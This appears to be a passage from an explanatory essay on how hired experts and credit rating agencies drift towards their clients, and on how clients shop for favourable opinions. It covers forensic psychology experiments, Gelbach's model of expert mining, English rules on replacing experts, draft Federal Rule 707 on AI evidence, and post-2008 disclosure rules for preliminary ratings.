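Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of up to 0.85, where d is the difference between the prosecution and defence experts' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80 per cent of defence experts did.

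The experts were assigned to sides at random, so neither the lawyer's choice of expert nor the experts' choice of side can explain the gap. Each group should have contained about the same mix of severe and lenient scorers, so the gap must come from what happened after the assignment. The researchers call this effect adversarial allegiance.

The experiment cannot show which part of the job caused the drift, because the lawyer's talk, the fee and the prospect of more work all came from the same side. An expert who deliberately adjusted a score in the hope of being rehired would be catering rather than showing allegiance. In follow-up surveys, the participants agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it. Older experts suspected younger ones of it, and those in the public sector suspected those in private practice. These answers suggest that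 much of the bias was unintentional, although an expert who had knowingly adjusted a score would be unlikely to admit it.

*Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a blog post about a later review by Murrie and Boccaccini, lists competing explanations for this allegiance. The psychologist Stanley Brodsky has pointed to group loyalty. Tess Neal and Tom Grisso stress people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their expectations, and more cynical observers blame money. Murrie and Boccaccini think any of these could matter, depending on the expert and the situation.

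There was also no neutral group, so nobody can say whether the prosecution's experts became too severe, the defence's became too lenient, or both. The averages hide differences between experts. Murrie said that not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

### What selection adds in real trials

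In real cases, lawyers choose their experts and then influence them, so the gap between opposing experts reflects both selection and allegiance. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* reports that a 2009 study by Murrie's team found higher PCL-R scores from state experts than from defence experts for the same offenders (d above 0.83).

That is about as large as the biggest effect in the experiment, but the similarity does not rule out selection, because the two numbers are not comparable. In the experiment, everyone scored the same offenders, so the scores for a file varied only because the experts differed. In real cases, scores also vary because the offenders differ, so the same d probably represents a bigger gap in points. Selection may well account for some of the difference, but these studies do not show how much.

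Even when an instrument leaves little room for judgment in scoring, experts can present the same risk score differently. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* surveyed evaluators and found that those working for the defence preferred to report five-year reoffending rates and emphasise the uncertainty of the estimate. Prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates and to compare the offender with a high-risk group.

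Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, studied selection on its own. She asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Would accept capital cases from | Share of psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
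|---|---|---|
| Any side | 68% | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 20% | 2.69 |
| The defence, or the defence and the court | 9% | 2.04 |
| The court only | 2% | 3.24 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0% | – |

Psychologists who most strongly opposed the death penalty tended to work only for the defence or stay out of capital cases. The experts available to prosecutors therefore dislike the death penalty less than the profession as a whole, although on average they still do not support it. The effect is limited, since most of the psychologists would work for anyone.

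Neal's survey records what experts said they would do, but not which cases they took or how lawyers choose among willing experts. The direct evidence about selection is therefore more limited than the evidence about allegiance, even though lawyers select experts openly.

### Later experiments

Later studies suggest that allegiance depends on the case and on what the researchers measure. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 article by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, who randomly assigned 100 experts on children's suggestibility to the prosecution or the defence. They gave each expert either a fairly sound or a highly suggestive police interview with a five-year-old who was said to be a victim of sexual abuse.

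In McAuliff and Arter's study, experts who reviewed a sound police interview with a child planned to make points in court that favoured the side that had hired them, while those who reviewed a suggestive interview concentrated on its flaws whichever side they worked for. Which side hired them had no significant effect on how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. McAuliff and Arter think allegiance to the hiring side may still be common in practice, because most police interviews are neither excellent nor terrible.

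In Germany, Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. Participants received a letter and the summary of a phone call from the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court, then rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. The three groups did not differ significantly, and all were sceptical, with average ratings between 19 and 32.

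The groups did differ in the evidence they found most important. The researchers scored each participant's choices from −1 (all favoured the defence) to +1 (all supported the allegation). Participants hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower on average than those hired by the victim's lawyer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. More than half the participants were still students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology.

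Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from opposing lawyers. One set produced allegiance and the other did not. Otzipka and Volbert's participants knew they were taking part in research, whereas Murrie's in the 2013 study thought they had a paying client who might hire them again. This may help explain the weaker results. Murrie's deception would be difficult to repeat, and Boccaccini doubts that anyone in the field would believe the team a second time.

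Attempts to reduce the bias have mostly failed. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare three explanations of the allegation in a grid, marking which evidence counted against each one, but this made no significant difference. In the earlier experiments, telling participants to consider evidence on both sides or giving them alternative scenarios had little or no effect.

### Consulting many experts and calling one

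A litigant can keep consulting experts, even neutral and honest ones, until one gives the answer they want. Gelbach calls this "expert mining", by analogy with rerunning statistical tests until one gives the desired result.

He imagines a lawsuit over whether a piece of land is contaminated. The soil test detects contamination in 75 per cent of contaminated samples and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of clean ones. Each expert runs the test once and reports the result truthfully.

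If the soil is contaminated, a defendant who consults *n* experts has a probability of 1 − 0.75ⁿ of getting at least one report that it is clean. With one expert the chance is 25 per cent, and with ten it is 94 per cent. The jury sees the same favourable report either way. The last column of the table shows how much the report should change the belief of a juror who starts at even odds and knows how many experts the defendant was prepared to consult. It follows from Gelbach's figures by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

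| Experts consulted | Chance of a "clean" report on contaminated soil | Probability that the soil is clean, given such a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 79% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% |
| 5 | 76% | 57% |
| 10 | 94% | 51% |
| 16 | 99% | 50% |

Suppose a defendant submits an expert's report that the soil is clean. A juror who assumes that the defendant asked only one expert will think the soil is probably clean, but if the defendant asked ten and submitted the most favorable report, it is almost no evidence that the soil is clean.

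Expert mining is usually harder for the plaintiff. If the soil is clean, the plaintiff needs a false alarm, which happens in only 5 per cent of tests. With 15 experts, the plaintiff has a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one. On average, a plaintiff with clean soil needs 20 experts to get a helpful result, compared with four for a defendant with contaminated soil. Gelbach expects this imbalance to be common because tests often have a lower false-alarm rate than miss rate.

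If enough money is at stake, each side will keep hiring experts until it finds one who supports its case. The jury will then hear one favourable expert from each side whatever the truth is, so it will learn nothing from the testimony.

If a single expert ran the test ten times and reported only the helpful result, the other side could discover this by questioning the expert. It could then ask the judge to exclude the testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Dividing the ten tests among ten experts has the same statistical effect, but the other side questions only the one who testifies. Gelbach doubts that the legal profession's ethics rules forbid this, since that expert is telling the truth.

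Robertson thinks the comparison with soil tests is weak. An expert can easily run another test, but consulting another expert takes many hours of work and carries some risk that the jury will find out. A competent lawyer will usually pick the expert most likely to agree rather than draw experts at random, and so will have consulted only one.

Nobody knows how common expert mining is. Courts have rarely dealt with accusations of it, but Gelbach points out that the rules that keep these consultations secret would also keep judges from noticing it.

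### Telling the jury how many experts said no

The judge Richard Posner proposed requiring lawyers to name every expert they approached before settling on a witness. A jury could then infer that a party whose witness was its twentieth choice had a weak case. Without such a rule, a wary juror can discount all hired experts, but doing so also penalises a litigant who approached only one.

Gelbach shows that disclosure would discourage expert mining without ending it. In his example, the soil test misses contamination 20 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If a plaintiff's first expert finds no contamination, a juror who started at even odds and saw only that result would put the chance of contamination at about 17 per cent.

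Suppose the plaintiff then hires a second expert, who finds contamination, and discloses both results. The probability of this pair of results is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the soil is contaminated and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it is clean. The chance of contamination is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0475), or about 77 per cent. Misses are four times as common as false alarms, so the negative result is more likely to be the wrong one.

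The plaintiff still gains by asking again, but the jury is no longer misled. Gelbach is therefore unsure whether courts should also exclude evidence from any expert after the first, which would stop mining completely. More opinions, fully disclosed, should make verdicts more accurate, though they cost money. A litigant may also have good reason to replace an expert who writes badly or cannot explain an opinion aloud. If courts do exclude later experts, Gelbach suggests they let the party offer an innocent explanation for hiring them.

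Both policies depend on lawyers admitting whom they consulted. Gelbach replies that much of the exchange of evidence before American trials already depends on lawyers' honesty, and that penalties could be aimed at lawyers, who appear in court repeatedly.

Disclosure would also make it riskier for lawyers to prepare their cases. US law protects a lawyer's preparatory work because a lawyer who may have to reveal unfavourable findings has a reason not to look for them. A lawyer who can safely get a discouraging opinion may drop a hopeless claim or advise the client to settle. Gelbach suggests that judges could review reports privately and black out unrelated material, but this would not help a litigant harmed by the unfavourable opinion itself.

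Robertson objects that a litigant who handpicked an agreeable expert could truthfully disclose that it had consulted only one. Gelbach concedes that in fields such as competition economics, a party could study experts' public views before hiring one. Requiring parties to disclose how many experts they consulted therefore makes it harder to hide unfavorable opinions, but does almost nothing to stop parties from choosing experts they expect to agree with them.

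### The English price for a second expert

English courts have used their control over expert evidence to obtain the first expert's opinion when a litigant switches to another. In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon Plc* (2011), a man who had fallen in the pub company's kitchen said he had chronic pain all over his body, for which doctors had found no physical cause. Before suing, he followed the official procedure for injury claims and proposed three orthopaedic surgeons, to whom the company did not object. According to the Academy of Experts' *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon Plc*, he obtained a report from one of the three but did not want to rely on it. He then sued with a report from a surgeon who was not on the list.

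He needed the court's permission to use the new surgeon, and the company asked to see the first report. The lawyer Richard McKeown explains that the Court of Appeal decided courts should usually give such permission only if the claimant discloses the first report. The claimant can keep the report confidential, but only by giving up the new expert.

A 2013 ruling, summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Adams & Ors v Allen & Overy & Ors (2013)*, extended the principle from personal injury to all kinds of litigation and applied it to experts replaced after a lawsuit had begun.

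The condition has an advantage over disclosing a number, because the court can read what the first expert wrote and judge whether there was a good reason to look elsewhere. It may also help the parties settle. Payne and Urquhart observe in *Closing down sale* that defendants tended to distrust a claimant's second expert and so became less willing to settle.

The lawyer Paul England (2011), in *Further pressure on expert privilege*, saw the case as part of a wider threat to the confidentiality of litigation. The rule also has a gap. The pub company knew about the first surgeon because the claimant had named him, but a claimant who quietly consults a surgeon before proposing anyone leaves no such record. These legal commentaries are based on principle and do not measure whether English litigants now shop for experts less.

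### Experts whom neither side handpicks

A court can appoint its own expert, which stops either party from selecting one or hiding an opinion. German courts normally do this. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants hired by the court chose evidence that fell between the choices of the two opposing groups, though it did not differ significantly from either.

US federal judges can also appoint their own experts but rarely do. Robertson's *Blind expertise* says that court appointments raise legitimate concerns about accuracy. A jury may give the court's expert extra weight even when that expert is mistaken, although the parties can still call their own experts. English courts can instead order the two sides to share a single joint expert, so the case may depend on one person's judgment.

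Some Australian courts keep the parties' experts but make them meet and work through their disagreements, a practice formally called concurrent evidence and nicknamed "hot tubbing". *Adversarial allegiance* recommends this practice to reduce bias but gives no measurements of its effect. Concurrent evidence might expose an expert who has drifted from normal professional opinion, but it cannot reveal the opinions of experts whom a party consulted and dropped.

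Robertson's own remedy lets litigants decide whether to use an expert's opinion but keeps the expert from knowing which side asked for it. A litigant pays an intermediary, who picks a qualified expert, perhaps at random from a list, to review the case. If the litigant likes the opinion, it can call the expert at trial, but it must then disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question. Otherwise, it can keep the opinion secret and hire an ordinary expert or settle.

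The scheme addresses selection, because the intermediary chooses the expert, and allegiance, because the expert does not know which side to favour. A litigant can still suppress a blinded opinion and go back to handpicking an expert. Robertson accepts this so that litigants will use the scheme. He expects that the other side would then often obtain a favourable blinded opinion of its own, and that jurors would trust that opinion more than a hired expert's.

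Mock trials at least partly support this last expectation. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. Jurors found a blinded expert more credible and voted more often for the side that used one, according to a summary in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016).

The new experiments in that 2016 chapter used deliberating juries in a civil case and individual mock jurors in a criminal one. Blinded experts had a large effect on the deliberations, though other facts and the jurors' cultural values also mattered. In the criminal case, a blinded expert for the defence made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded expert for the prosecution did not give the prosecution a similar advantage. Prosecutors would therefore have less reason to volunteer for the scheme.

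These results show that jurors trust blinded experts, but not whether blinded experts are more often right. The 2013 experiment gives some reason to expect blinding to improve opinions, because experts' scores changed according to who they thought had hired them. However, a blinded expert may still be able to guess from the case file which side hired them.

### Evidence from machines

The rules for expert witnesses assume a witness whom the other side can question. A litigant may instead want to offer an AI model's conclusion with no expert to explain it. The US federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to cover this. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes the draft, which applies to machine-generated evidence that Rule 702 would cover if a human witness presented it. A judge may admit such evidence only if it meets Rule 702's requirements. The draft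 exempts basic scientific instruments.

The rule was still a draft in late 2026. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and on May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. The committee's parent body agreed in June and sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), by Maya Williams of the law firm Proskauer. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

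The American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Williams reports that the Justice Department agreed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and thought the proposal addressed a speculative future need. Others objected to its scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include a computer printout. The law professor Andrea Roth suggested the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also answered critics who feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert, pointing out that parties could already do so.

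These main objections did not include repeated prompting, where a party runs a model many times and submits only the answer it likes, though an individual commenter may have raised it. Robertson's argument that experts are too expensive to mine does not apply, because rerunning a model costs very little. Under Gelbach's reading of Rule 702, results obtained this way should fail the reliability test, and Rule 707 would extend that test to AI output offered without a witness. But Rule 707 as drafted does not require the party to disclose how many times it ran the model.

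## Credit ratings: when an audience can discount a chosen opinion

Professional bond investors usually know that the borrower chose and paid the rating agency, whereas jurors seldom know how a litigant found its expert. Investors also have money at stake, so they should be as able as any audience to discount an opinion the client chose. Economists have used credit ratings to work out when this discounting protects an audience and when it fails.

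### How an issuer buys a rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and lower grades. Agencies divide most grades into notches, such as AA+ and AA−. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. The client is the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt. The audience includes regulators as well as investors. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, explain that ratings help determine how much capital banks and insurers must hold and what pension funds may buy.

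Issuers pay for nearly all ratings. According to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009), 98 per cent of the ratings then outstanding from registered agencies came from agencies that charged the issuer.

A rating agency usually gives an issuer a preliminary, or indicative, rating, and the issuer then decides whether to have it published. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, note that agencies typically earned their fee only if they issued the rating. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

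Shopping mattered most in structured finance, where a bank pools loans or other debts and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if the loans are risky. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are securities of this kind, and before 2008 many held tranches of earlier mortgage deals. Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

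*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how banks obtained these ratings. The bank proposed a structure to the agencies and argued with analysts who resisted it. It could tell one agency what a rival had indicated. If an agency still would not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract, and investors never learned of that agency's rating. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team that rated many of the CDOs, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

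### Why hiding a bad rating should fail

In theory, this secrecy should not help the issuer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981. Suppose an issuer has a rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and investors know it has one. The issuer can publish the rating or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

If investors treated silence as an average rating, 3, every issuer with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The silent issuers would then have ratings from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would publish. In the end only issuers with a 1 stay silent, and investors are right to treat silence as the lowest rating. Economists call this unravelling.

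Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, apply the argument to issuers that can buy several ratings. If investors know which ratings an issuer has bought, even if they don't know the results, the issuer has to publish them all, because investors will assume the worst about any that are missing.

Unravelling stops if investors cannot tell whether a manager has anything to hide, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Silence could mean that the manager has no news or is concealing bad news. Investors allow for both possibilities, so a manager with very bad news does better by keeping quiet. Unravelling also stops if investors ignore silence, which is called selection neglect.

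Rating shopping makes the investors' task even harder, because the issuer publishes a good rating and investors have to guess how many others it left out.

### What one favourable opinion is worth

Suppose good and bad assets are equally common, and each rater, judging independently and honestly, is right 70 per cent of the time. A good asset then gets a "yes" with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If the issuer asked one rater and got a yes, the chance that the asset is good is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70 per cent.

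Now suppose the issuer is willing to ask up to five raters, stopping at the first yes and publishing only that. As with Gelbach's soil tests, the chance of at least one yes rises with the number of raters. With five, it is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 per cent, for a good asset and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, for a bad one. An asset with one published yes therefore has a 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.832), or about 55 per cent, chance of being good.

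If investors could see the whole record, they would judge the asset much more accurately. Suppose it is no, no, yes. A good asset produces that record with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, and a bad one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The chance that the asset is good is therefore 0.063 / 0.21, or 30 per cent. Investors would not need to consider why the issuer stopped asking, because they could count the refusals.

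The 55 per cent is an average over records that investors would value very differently. The asset has a 70 per cent chance of being good if the yes came first, 50 per cent if it came second, and 7 per cent if it came fifth.

| What investors see | What they know about the issuer | Chance that the asset is good |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | It asked one rater | 70% |
| One yes | It was prepared to ask up to five | 55% |
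| One yes | Half of issuers ask one rater, half are prepared to ask five | 60% |
| No, no, yes | This is the full record | 30% |
| Three yeses | It was prepared to ask up to five | 84% |

In the third row, the investor knows that some issuers shop but not which ones. If a good asset is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, this investor should pay $60 for any asset with one yes. An asset whose issuer asked only one rater is worth $70 on average, so that issuer loses $10. A shopper's asset is worth $55 on average, so the shopper gains $5. The investor breaks even overall, so shoppers gain at the expense of honest issuers by hiding their shopping.

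The last row shows how an issuer can still persuade investors who suspect it of shopping. With five raters to ask, 84 per cent of good assets can collect three yeses, but only 16 per cent of bad ones can. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), by Mike Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte, models a client who secretly buys one imperfect signal after another and can hide the bad ones. If the signals are accurate enough, the client can persuade the audience by showing enough good ones. But if the client can present only a few signals and has a lot to gain, nothing it shows will convince the audience, which knows the client would have kept buying signals until it had good ones to show.

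In Emeric Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), an audience that understands the client's incentives can estimate how much research the client must have done, and will be suspicious if the client shows less. The client may then waste effort on more research than the question deserves, just to avoid looking as if it has hidden something.

### Three explanations of inflated ratings

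Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and until the mid-2000s upgrades were more common than downgrades. Any theory that blames payment or shopping therefore has to explain why the trouble came so late. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, propose that it came because assets became more complex.

In their model, every agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, and the issuer publishes the best one. The issuer gains little by choosing when the asset is simple, because the forecasts are nearly the same, and gains more when the asset is complex and honest forecasts differ widely. The size of the effect follows from a standard result in statistics. If forecasts follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of *s*, the highest of three is on average 0.85*s* too high, and the highest of five is 1.16*s* too high. For a $100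 asset, the highest of three forecasts is on average 85 cents too high if the standard deviation is $1, and $8.50 too high if it is $10.

The overstatement grows with the number of agencies, so Skreta and Veldkamp expected more competition to worsen the problem. Their explanation depends on investors not correcting for the issuer's choice. An investor who knew the number of forecasts and how much they varied could subtract the expected error.

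Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an agency receives an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors, such as hedge funds, recognize inflated ratings, while trusting investors take them at face value. The researchers suggest some pension fund managers are trusting because their pay depends little on how the investments turn out.

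An agency that calls a bad investment good earns its fee but damages its reputation if the investment defaults. It therefore has the most reason to inflate ratings in a boom, when many investors are trusting and defaults are rare. It also has more reason to inflate them for large or repeat clients. This practice, called catering, can happen even if there is only one agency.

Two opinions contain more information than one, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating and lets it buy only the better of the two. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market works less efficiently with two agencies than with one. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became less reliable as Fitch competed more strongly with S&P and Moody's.

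Shopping can do harm even if the agencies are honest and investors reason perfectly. Sangiorgi and Spatt assume both, and change only one thing, which is that investors cannot see which agencies the issuer has approached. An issuer with one favourable rating sometimes buys another, because two favourable ratings raise the price further. If the second is unfavourable, the issuer hides it. Investors who see a single rating then pay

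price = V(yes) − *p* × [V(yes) − V(yes and no)]

V is the value of the project given the ratings in brackets, and *p* is the probability that the issuer is hiding a refusal. The amount subtracted is the "selective disclosure discount".

In one of their numerical examples, a project costs $1 million and returns $2 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Forty per cent of projects are good, and each rating is right 90 per cent of the time. A project with one favourable rating has an expected return of $1.71 million. If a second rating is unfavourable, the two cancel out and the expected return falls to $0.8 million, less than the project costs.

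If half the issuers with a favourable first rating buy a second, 18 per cent of those that publish a single rating are hiding a refusal, and their projects sell for $1.55 million each. An issuer hiding a refusal is overpaid for a project worth $0.8 million, while one that asked only once is underpaid for a project worth $1.71 million. Investors break even on average, but issuers go ahead with projects that everyone would have abandoned if they had seen both ratings. If 94 per cent of issuers with a favourable first rating buy a second, the price falls to $1 million and investing is no longer worthwhile for any of them.

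Issuers as a group would be better off if they could promise not to shop for ratings. Agencies would not benefit, because an issuer will pay more for a rating it can hide. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, agencies can choose whether to disclose their contacts with issuers, but disclosure does not last because an agency can always gain by offering secrecy at a higher fee.

### Securities with one rating and securities with two

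If agencies are honest and issuers merely choose among them, a security with two AAA ratings has passed two tests and should be safer than a security with one. An issuer with only one AAA rating may have failed to get another.

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for this pattern in 30,499 structured tranches, comparing their ratings when issued with their ratings in January 2008. After allowing for the type of security and the year of issue, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For tranches that started at AAA, the difference was 13.8 points. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with downgrades for 13 per cent of tranches with one rating, 16 per cent of those with two and 22 per cent of those with three. But these groups contained different kinds of securities from different years, and issuers may have sought extra ratings for the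 ones that were hardest to judge.

S&P had rated about 70 per cent of the tranches with a single rating, and those had the worst record. Its model for CDOs backed by company debt had assumed that defaults in one industry were unrelated to defaults in another, which made the pools look safer. When S&P updated its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals under review in December 2005, 14 of the deals had ratings from S&P alone. Mark Adelson, a researcher at the investment bank Nomura, thought ratings shopping was probably the reason.

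Shopping of this kind cannot explain most of the collapse in ratings, because only about 6 per cent of the tranches had a single rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. They also noted that two ratings do not rule out shopping, because an issuer that can threaten to use only one agency may get lenient treatment from both.

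Griffin and colleagues found that a second rating gave no added protection. Their sample covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. About 85 per cent of the AAA debt had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. For CDOs rated by only one of the two, the odds of an "event of default", a breach of conditions set out in the prospectus, were roughly a quarter to a third of the odds for CDOs rated by both.

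The two studies disagree partly because they covered different securities and periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied securities that CDOs had bought, and their data end before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs' own tranches until June 2010. Among CDOs backed by the same broad kind of securities, they still found that those with two ratings did worse. But only 11 per cent of their CDOs had one rater, and those may have been unusual. Banks may also have sought two ratings for their weakest deals, or sold deals with two ratings to less sophisticated buyers.

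The better evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues obtained both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30 per cent on average, and their estimates of how far defaults would happen together differed by 57 per cent. The agencies' models therefore allowed different amounts of AAA debt, yet in the wider sample the agencies agreed on 96 per cent of the debt that both had rated and at least one had rated AAA.

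The agencies reached the same answer by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche ten percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P approved about seven points more than its own model supported. When S&P's model allowed ten points more, Moody's added about 3.5 points. Honest agencies working separately would have no reason to move towards each other's results.

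CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. This counts against the innocent explanation that the agencies were allowing for something their models left out, such as the quality of the CDO's manager, because adjustments based on good information should not predict downgrades. When S&P had originally judged a deal's assets riskier than Moody's did, it also cut that deal's rating further than Moody's did, as if returning to its first opinion.

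This favours catering over the explanation that issuers merely choose among honest agencies. Shopping is still relevant, as Griffin and colleagues say. An agency has to worry about a lenient rival only because the issuer can go to one.

### Whether audiences discount in practice

Investors make some allowance for the issuer's choice of agency. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that corporate bond issuers tended to use agencies whose ratings were biased in their favour, especially if the bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after selling the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them. The effects were strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts.

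Buyers of CDOs were also suspicious, and demanded about 0.05 of a percentage point more interest on AAA tranches that only one of the two main agencies had rated. Unravelling would lead them to do this, since a missing rating might be a refusal. The higher interest also gave issuers a reason to pay for a second opinion. Griffin and colleagues estimate that even a slightly smaller difference added about $1.5 million to the price of a typical deal, three times the usual rating fee of about $500,000. But the buyers' suspicion was misdirected, because the deals with two ratings turned out to be worse. Investors discounted tranches with a missing rating, but the yields at issuance did not reflect the agencies' adjustments, which investors could not see.

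Laboratory experiments can test discounting more cleanly, because the researchers know what the sender has hidden. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) turned the unravelling argument into a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

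Senders revealed high numbers and withheld many of the low ones. This was a good strategy because guessers guessed too high when a number was withheld. The senders' stated beliefs about how guessers would react were accurate on average. The guessers' error was largest when they did not get repeated feedback.

Investors in AAA securities had a similar difficulty before 2007, because defaults were so rare that investors seldom learned whether a rating had been too generous.

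The participants in Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) had even less excuse for being misled. They had to estimate an unknown quantity from several numbers but saw only those that fitted with the first number they had received, and they could work out from the rules that others were missing. A substantial share simply averaged the numbers they saw. For many, the missing numbers did not come to mind at all, and the mistake became more common as the calculation became more complex.

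Jin and colleagues' guessers knew that information had been withheld but were not skeptical enough about it, whereas many of Enke's participants did not think about what they had not seen. Telling an audience how many advisers the client consulted should help with both problems, because it reminds people that something is missing and gives them a number to use when discounting the opinion they see. A general warning that issuers sometimes shop for ratings does neither very well.

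The experiments involved small stakes and short games, so they do not show how prone a bond fund with its own analysts is to the same mistakes. Kronlund's results suggest that such investors do better, at least with ordinary corporate bonds.

### Disclosure rules since 2008

The first reform changed when agencies got paid. Under a 2008 settlement with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, the three main agencies agreed to charge for preliminary reviews, whatever rating they gave. In Bolton and colleagues' model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still shop for ratings. They therefore also recommend automatic disclosure of every rating an issuer obtains. They warn that an agency paid in advance may take less care, so regulators might also have to check its methods. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, charging for every opinion makes shopping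 more expensive but doesn't end it.

In October 2009 the SEC proposed the disclosure that the theory calls for. An issuer that used a rating to sell registered securities would have had to disclose any final ratings it had not used. According to SEC staff, it would also have had to disclose preliminary ratings from agencies it did not end up using. The SEC was concerned that investors had not been told about rating shopping, which might affect how much they trusted the ratings they saw. In 1994 it had proposed making issuers disclose the ratings they obtained, but dropped the idea after mixed comments.

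The SEC never adopted the 2009 proposal on preliminary ratings either. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, did not require it, and Sangiorgi and Spatt think the work the act did require pushed it off the agenda. Rules the SEC adopted in 2014 cover ratings that an issuer has decided to publish, but not indicative ratings from agencies the issuer turned away.

The European Union put the duty on the agencies instead. An agency must publish the names of the issuers and debts to which it has given an initial review or preliminary rating. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, explained how this works in its *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022). The requirement applies if an agency uses its normal rating scale to indicate what public rating it would give. The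 agency must update its list on the first Wednesday of each month and keep each entry for five years.

The list does not include the rating itself. A fully sceptical investor would not need it, since an issuer that approached three agencies and published one rating has probably hidden two worse ones. An investor like those in Enke's experiment would have to check every agency's list to notice that anything was missing.

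A greater weakness is that an agency can delay an entry for confidentiality until 30 days after the end of the month in which a rival publishes a rating. In ESMA's example, one agency gives a preliminary opinion on 15 March and another publishes a rating on 25 May. The first agency has until 30 June to add the deal to its list, which it publishes in early July. Someone who bought the bond in May would find out about the first agency's opinion more than a month later. One respondent to the consultation raised this problem, but ESMA made no change because it saw no conflict with other rules. Another respondent pointed out that the guidelines could not fully eliminate shopping because they do not bind issuers.

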